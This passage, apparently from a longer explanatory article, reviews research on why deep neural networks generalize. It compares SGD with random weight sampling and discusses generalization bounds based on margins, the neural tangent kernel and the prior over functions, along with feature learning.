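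The correlation also appeared in other systems. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the group trained fully connected and convolutional networks with Adam. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch, cut the convolutional network's error from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also raised the probability of the best function found, under both Adam and the Gaussian process, so at least part of the gain came from the architecture. The group also found a reasonable correlation for an LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence, trained on 45,000 film reviews and tested on 50. On radar measurements of the ionosphere, with 301 training examples, Adam had the lower error, 4.59% against 5.41%.

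### The "almost"

The paper's full title ends with "Well, almost", because SGD's settings do shift the probabilities. With Adam and the logistic loss, the MNIST network's error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate cut the error for batches of 512 to 2.14% and made the probabilities of the most common functions very similar to those for batches of 128. With squared error as the loss, larger batches generalized better instead. Among the optimizers, Adam and Adagrad gave similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

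Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, and they are small compared with the 50% error of guessing. But increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 more than doubled the number of mistakes, which matters to someone choosing between two working networks.

The agreement became much weaker when the group gave 20% of the training images random labels. SGD's average error rose to 13.4%, against 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. The basin argument predicts this, since noisy labels rule out the simplest functions and leave smaller differences in volume among the rest. The premise that SGD finds functions in proportion to P(f) therefore seems to hold only when the data are fairly clean. The result doesn't support the rival theory either, because SGD's own contribution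 here made generalization worse.

The experiments have other limits. All the tasks have two classes, and the test sets have at most 100 examples because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed. P_B comes from a theory of infinitely wide networks, and with the logistic loss it needs a further approximation. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling on networks of finite width and found larger differences between Bayesian networks and SGD. A more direct test is to draw the weights of an ordinary network at random.

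### Guess and check

In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with a procedure they called guess and check. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, tested the network on the training examples, and repeated this until a network classified all of them correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters. The task was to separate two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using between 2 and 32 training examples.

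The training sets were tiny because guessing takes so many draws. If the labels had no pattern, a random network would fit 16 of them about once in 65,000 draws and 32 of them about once in 4 billion. The network was still heavily overparameterized for the task, since it could fit its training examples while getting all 10,000 test examples wrong.

Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check had test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that good solutions take up more of parameter space than bad ones. This is close to Louis's view. For larger training sets they used other gradient-free methods, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. The resulting networks also generalized about as well as those trained with SGD, though Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that this doesn't directly test the volume hypothesis.

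According to the slides, the experiment compared only networks with similar training loss after normalizing the weights. Without this restriction, SGD "would perform much much better", because most networks found by guess and check have a high loss. If SGD helps by finding low-loss solutions among those that fit the data, the restriction hides an effect that the experiment should measure.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a second problem. Starting SGD from weights between −1 and 1 makes the network's outputs very large. With outputs this large, the loss and its gradient are almost zero once the network labels the training examples correctly, so training stalls with the decision boundary still close to the examples. The standard Kaiming initialization avoids this by scaling the starting weights to the size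 of each layer. Guess and check is unaffected because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change the labels it predicts.

They generated 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. These are the average test accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8 |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6 |
| SGD, Kaiming initialization | 96.3 |

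Without SGD, random sampling therefore achieves about 70% of the improvement over guessing, which supports Louis's account of why networks generalize at all. But SGD cuts the remaining error from 17.2% to 3.7%, which is far more than a small correction. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, and the further training improved almost all of them, even though they already fitted the training data perfectly.

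Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of three kinds of network: LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but about the same with guess and check. With SGD, wider networks also had larger margins, meaning that the decision boundary lay further from the examples, as one might expect from Soudry's theorem. Adding layers worsened generalization with guess and check, and either worsened it or left it unchanged with SGD. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the effect of depth from the architecture. They don't claim that depth hurts in general, since deep networks do well when there is plenty of data.

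These results are hard to reconcile with the MNIST experiment of Mingard and colleagues, where random sampling did slightly better than SGD. Guess and check used 16 training images, while the MNIST experiment used 10,000. Louis's group found that P_B and P_SGD matched more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, and guess and check can't handle training sets anywhere near that large. The two experiments also define a fit differently. Guess and check accepts any output with the right sign, however small, whereas the Gaussian process in the main MNIST experiment is fitted to outputs of −1 or +1 on the training images. It therefore gives little weight to networks that only just classify those images correctly, which may be part of the reason it did as well as SGD.

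### Theorems about random networks

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that guess and check generalizes if a sufficiently narrow network, the teacher, could have produced the labels. Let p be the probability that a random draw of the large network computes exactly the teacher's function. Guess and check will then stop after at most about 1/p draws, so it is effectively choosing from a list of 1/p functions. Classical theory covers choices from a finite list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε if the number of training examples exceeds

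(ln 1/p + 3 ln 2/δ) / ε.

The remaining step is to show that p is not too small. Suppose each weight can take only Q values, one of which is zero. The large network computes the same function as the teacher if some of its units have the teacher's weights and all its other units have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any of the Q values, so a huge number of weight settings compute the teacher's function.

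A network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 101,000 weights. Copying a teacher with 10 hidden units fixes 100 × 10 + 1,000 = 2,000 of them. If each weight has four possible values, ln 1/p is at most 2,000 × ln 4, or about 2,770. About 28,000 examples then guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. Under a bound that counts all the weights, the same guarantee would require 1.4 million examples.

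This is a rigorous version of part of Louis's account, for networks of finite width. It still assumes that the target is simple, here meaning that a narrow network can compute it. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that a guarantee at ResNet-50's actual ImageNet error would require a teacher network with 5% of ResNet-50's channels and about 159,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists. The theorem also doesn't cover SGD. It shows that bad solutions take up an exponentially small share of the space, but the paper leaves open whether practical training methods are biased toward them.

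Earlier proofs for deep networks required the weights to come from a fixed set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026) removed this restriction in *Deep lifts*. To examine whether generalization requires a special optimizer, they study a learner that picks uniformly among all the weights within a fixed range that fit the data. If a ReLU network of width w and depth d can produce the labels, and the large network has width W and depth D, the error after n examples is at most about wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The large network has roughly W²D weights, so when w and d are small, this bound is much lower than one proportional to the number of weights.

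Their result also allows for wrong labels, which the learner must fit along with the correct ones. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate is roughly Wε for a suitable number of examples and a depth that grows with that number. This bound is useful only for narrow networks or very clean data. With W = 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, Wε is 10, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

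Width hurts guess and check more in matrix factorization, a standard simplified model of a neural network. The task is to recover a matrix from incomplete measurements by writing it as a product of other matrices. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check falls to chance level as these matrices get wider, while gradient descent still succeeds. When the task is to fill in missing entries of a table, for example, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. With enough terms, the entries become practically independent, so the known entries don't help predict the missing ones. Image classifiers differ because even an infinitely wide network with random weights tends to give similar images similar outputs.

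This doesn't contradict Buzaglo and colleagues, whose guarantee also weakens as the large network gets wider. But it shows that the volume hypothesis can't be true of every architecture, and that gradient descent sometimes has a bias that random sampling lacks. The same paper proves that guess and check improves with depth in matrix factorization, whereas Peleg and Hein found that depth made it worse on small sets of images, so the effect of depth must depend on the network and the task.

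## Norm and margin bounds and the neural tangent kernel

The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues is a generalization bound. Such a bound guarantees, with high probability over the choice of training examples, that the error on new data stays below some number. A bound of 100% or more is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. With two balanced classes, a bound of 50% is hardly better, since random guessing does as well. Theorists have tried to get useful bounds from the size of a network's weights, the mathematics of infinitely wide networks and, in Louis's case, the prior over functions.

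### Weights and margins

Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published a much-cited bound of the first kind in 2017. For two classes labelled ±1, a network's margin on an example is its output multiplied by the correct label, so a large margin means a confident correct answer. Leaving out a small term for the confidence level, the bound has the form

error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + cλ/(γ√m).

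Here m is the number of training examples, γ is any positive threshold, and c collects constants, logarithms and the size of the inputs. The weights enter through λ, which is the product of the layers' spectral norms multiplied by a correction. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. The correction grows with the weights' distance from a fixed reference point, such as their starting values.

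If the layers together can stretch a change in the input at most tenfold, and the margin is 5, the input has to move by at least 0.5 before the predicted label changes. A network with a small λ/γ therefore can't change its answer abruptly between neighbouring inputs, which it would have to do to memorize random labels. Dividing by γ matters because doubling the last layer doubles a network's outputs without changing its predictions. Dinh's rescaling leaves the product of spectral norms unchanged, because the two scaling factors cancel.

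The bound does rise when the labels are corrupted, but the product grows quickly with depth. If each layer can double its input, ten layers give a factor of about 1,000 and twenty give about a million. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) that all the margin bounds they knew of for deep networks were vacuous.

In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found that several such bounds grew with the training set while the measured error fell. This can happen because λ and γ also depend on the data. If they stayed fixed, the √m would make the bound shrink as data accumulate. But if λ/γ grew in proportion to m, 100 times as much data would make the second term 10 times larger.

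They also proved that, for some artificial data, no bound based on two-sided uniform convergence can be useful. Such a bound limits the gap between training and test error for every network that training is likely to produce, on every typical training set. In their example, each trained network does well on new data but fails on a specially chosen data set that looks typical, so the bound on the gap has to be nearly 100%. This doesn't rule out tight bounds for other data, or one-sided bounds that apply only to networks with zero training error.

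### The neural tangent kernel

Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018. In a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data, so the output changes almost linearly with the weights:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f_θ₀(x),

where θ₀ is the starting point and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The NTK of two inputs, K(x, x′), is the dot product of their gradients. It measures how much a training step that raises the output on x also raises it on x′. With infinite width, standard scaling of the weights and very small steps, K stays fixed throughout training, so one can calculate where training ends.

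On the training set, K is an m × m table of similarities. Its eigenvectors are patterns of labels across the examples, and each has an eigenvalue ρ. With squared error as the loss, the unlearned part of a pattern shrinks as exp(−ηρt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. If two patterns have eigenvalues 100 and 1, the network has fitted less than 5% of the second by the time it has fitted 99% of the first. Training fits the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first, and the network generalizes well if the true labels consist mostly of those patterns.

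To measure the match, write the training labels as a vector y with component c_i along pattern i. Then

yᵀK⁻¹y = Σ c_i²/ρ_i.

The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is small when the labels follow the dominant patterns and large when they are random, because random labels spread over all the patterns, including those with tiny eigenvalues. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 2019 that the expected loss of a sufficiently wide two-layer network is at most about √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/m), where K is the corresponding kernel for that network. The square root of yᵀK⁻¹y is also roughly how far the weights move during training, so this is another bound based on the size of the weights, but it takes the labels into account.

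In 2020, Blake Bordelon and colleagues also used the NTK to predict the error itself for networks trained on MNIST, and their predictions closely matched the measured errors. Valle-Pérez and Louis rate these among the most accurate predictions from any established theory. They object that the method works only for squared error and requires the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's components, which Bordelon's team estimated from a sample larger than the training set.

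### Seven tests

Many theorists publish bounds with little testing, so Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed seven tests for any theory that predicts generalization error. The prediction should follow the true error when one changes the complexity of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture or the optimizer. It should also be numerically close to the true error, cheap enough to compute, and backed by a theorem whose assumptions hold. These were their verdicts in 2020:

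| Test | Margin bounds | NTK bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Data complexity | Pass | Pass |
| Training-set size | Mixed: several grow with more data | Unknown |
| Architecture | Mixed: most grow with width, all with depth | Fail: grow with depth, though width matters little |
| Optimizer | Mixed: often move the wrong way | Unknown |
| Close to true error | Fail: all vacuous | Mixed: some below 100%, but loose |
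| Cheap to compute | Pass | Pass, at least for fully connected networks |
| Rigorous | Pass | Pass, but often for unrealistic widths or step sizes |

Valle-Pérez and Louis add that the failures of margin bounds may not be fundamental. Some measures that aren't backed by a theorem predict generalization better than the bounds do. In 2018, Yiding Jiang and colleagues made much more accurate predictions using the distribution of margins at several hidden layers. Valle-Pérez and Louis suspect this works because functions with few inputs near the decision boundary also tend to be simple and have a high P(f), though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

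### A bound from the prior

Louis's own bound uses the marginal likelihood P(S), the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set. Valle Pérez and colleagues took it from earlier work on Bayesian classifiers and applied it to deep networks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln 1/P(S) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where ε is the average error of functions drawn from the Bayesian posterior. The 2020 version has slightly different logarithmic terms and covers almost every function drawn, not just the average.

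We can see why P(S) should limit the error by adding the training examples one at a time. Each example eliminates the functions that mislabel it. If those functions hold 10% of the remaining probability, P(S) shrinks by 10%, and a function drawn at random from those remaining had a 10% chance of mislabeling the example. So ln 1/P(S) is roughly the sum of the error rates at each step, and dividing by m gives their average. If the error falls as m^−α, with α between 0 and 1, this average is 1/(1 − α) times the error after m examples, or twice that error when α is ½. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that under such a power law, and a mild further condition, the bound falls at the same rate as the error.

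The 2018 experiments used 10,000 training images, with each data set's ten classes merged into two. These are the errors and bounds, in percent:

| Data | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0 | 48.5 | 34.1 | 51.8 |

For the convolutional network on MNIST, with δ = 0.05, a bound of 13.4% corresponds to a P(S) of about 10^−619. If all labellings were equally likely, P(S) would be 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3010, and the bound would be 50%. The network's bias therefore makes the correct training labels about 10^2391 times more probable than they would be if all labellings were equally likely. On CIFAR-10 the advantage is much smaller, and the fully connected network's bound is worse than chance.

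When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomized a growing share of the labels, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude, and the bound rose with the true error. Classical capacity measures can't rise with the error in this way.

For the 2020 paper, Valle-Pérez and Louis trained 19 architectures with Adam on five image data sets, varying the number of examples, in more than 1,000 experiments. Error fell with more examples at a rate that depended mainly on the data set. The bound's rate correlated well with the error's, although the exact values differed. The bound also distinguished the fully connected network, whose error fell at an unusual rate on two of the data sets. For a network trained on 1,000 images of Japanese characters, it correctly ranked average pooling above max-pooling, and both above no pooling. With 15,000 examples, it also correlated with the differences among modern architectures,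 but those differences were small and the match was far from exact.

They acknowledge that the bound fails the optimizer test, since P(S) doesn't depend on how the network is trained. It also misses the effect of width, because they calculate P(S) with the NNGP, which assumes infinite width. The calculation needs a further approximation that has no guaranteed accuracy, and its computing time grows with the cube of m, which limits it to about 100,000 examples. The theorem covers random sampling, not SGD, so its success with trained networks is evidence that the two behave similarly, but not a guarantee for any particular network or optimizer.

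### Learning early and learning well

In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues criticized the marginal likelihood, P(S), as a guide to generalization. It measures how probable the training data are under the prior, but a user wants to know how well the model predicts after seeing the data. A model that starts badly but learns fast can have a low P(S) and still predict better than a model with a higher one.

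Suppose model A gives the correct label a probability of 50% for the first 1,000 examples and 99% for the next 9,000, while model B gives it 95% throughout. Then ln 1/P(S) is about 780 for A and 510 for B. The bound is therefore lower for B, although A makes a fifth as many mistakes after the first 1,000 examples. Lotfi's team proposed scoring only the predictions for later examples.

The bound still holds, since it exceeds the error of both models, but P(S) becomes less useful for choosing between architectures. The problem is worst when learning curves cross. In the 2020 experiments, most architectures learned a given data set at similar rates, which may be why the bound ranked them reasonably well. The criticism matters less for explaining why networks generalize at all, because a P(S) thousands of orders of magnitude above chance can only come from a prior that suits the data.

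### Two kernels

The NNGP also has a kernel, the covariance between the outputs for two inputs when the weights are random. Conditioning the NNGP on the training data amounts to freezing the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network at random values and training only the last layer. The NTK describes training in which all the layers change, each by a tiny amount.

The quantity that measures how well labels match the NTK has a direct counterpart in Louis's account. The NNGP assigns outputs y a probability density proportional to exp(−½yᵀK⁻¹y), where K is now the NNGP's kernel instead of the NTK, and P(S) adds up this density over all outputs with the correct signs. Louis would say that labels have a high prior probability where a kernel theorist would say that they line up with the kernel's dominant patterns. He attributes this high probability to the simplicity bias and to the simplicity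 of real labels.

In the group's 2021 comparison with SGD, the NTK reportedly found functions that account for 65.8% of SGD's probability, compared with 97.70% for the NNGP in the main MNIST experiment. This suggests that the NNGP better describes which functions SGD finds. It doesn't show which kernel predicts generalization better, because two methods can disagree about individual functions and still have similar average errors.

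### Features that change

In both infinite-width limits, training leaves the network's internal features unchanged, whereas real networks learn new ones. Convolutional networks, for example, learn to detect edges, then textures, then parts of objects. Many researchers think this feature learning is the main reason deep networks work so well, but neither kernel includes it.

Louis (2025), in the March slides *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, compares two ways of training a convolutional network on MNIST. With the hidden layers frozen at random values, the network used all 1,024 features of its last hidden layer. With every layer trained, it relied mainly on ten, one for each digit. Both versions fitted the training set perfectly and had good test accuracy. SGD could have fitted the data without changing the features, and Louis lists why SGD changes them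 as an open question.

Strong feature learning doesn't guarantee generalization either. In the same slides, an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 ended up with about ten dominant features whether none, 10% or all of the labels were random.

Göring, London and colleagues, with Louis as senior author, tested this more widely in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025). They distinguish the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the internal representation changes, from feature quality, which they define as the NTK's error minus the trained network's error. If strength predicted generalization, it should differ between networks trained on true labels and on shuffled ones. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed by about the same amount during training with true and shuffled labels.

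They also used staircase functions, in which each term builds on the one before, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The kernel did change more for true labels than for shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and left the test error much the same. Measures based on the last layer's features also failed to separate true labels from shuffled ones.

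An earlier draft was titled "Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks", which overstates the results. The experiments show that existing measures of feature-learning strength predict generalization poorly, but the paper also contains some of the best evidence that features matter. On staircase functions, and on functions that depend on only a few directions in the input, trained networks beat their own NTK by orders of magnitude once they had more than about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two were comparable up to about 10,000 examples.

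Louis reports a similar pattern for the residual network on CIFAR-10. Somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 training examples, its features collapsed to about ten and its test error began to fall faster. The matching NNGP's error kept falling more steadily. Much of the evidence for Louis's account comes from training sets of 10,000 images or fewer and from fairly easy tasks, where fixed features do comparatively well.

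This is a serious problem for the NNGP calculations, but not necessarily for the parameter-function map. If one drew the weights of a finite network at random and kept only the draws that fitted a staircase function, the remaining networks might well have useful features, because networks without them would rarely fit. The NNGP can't be used to test this because its features are fixed, and guess and check is too slow.
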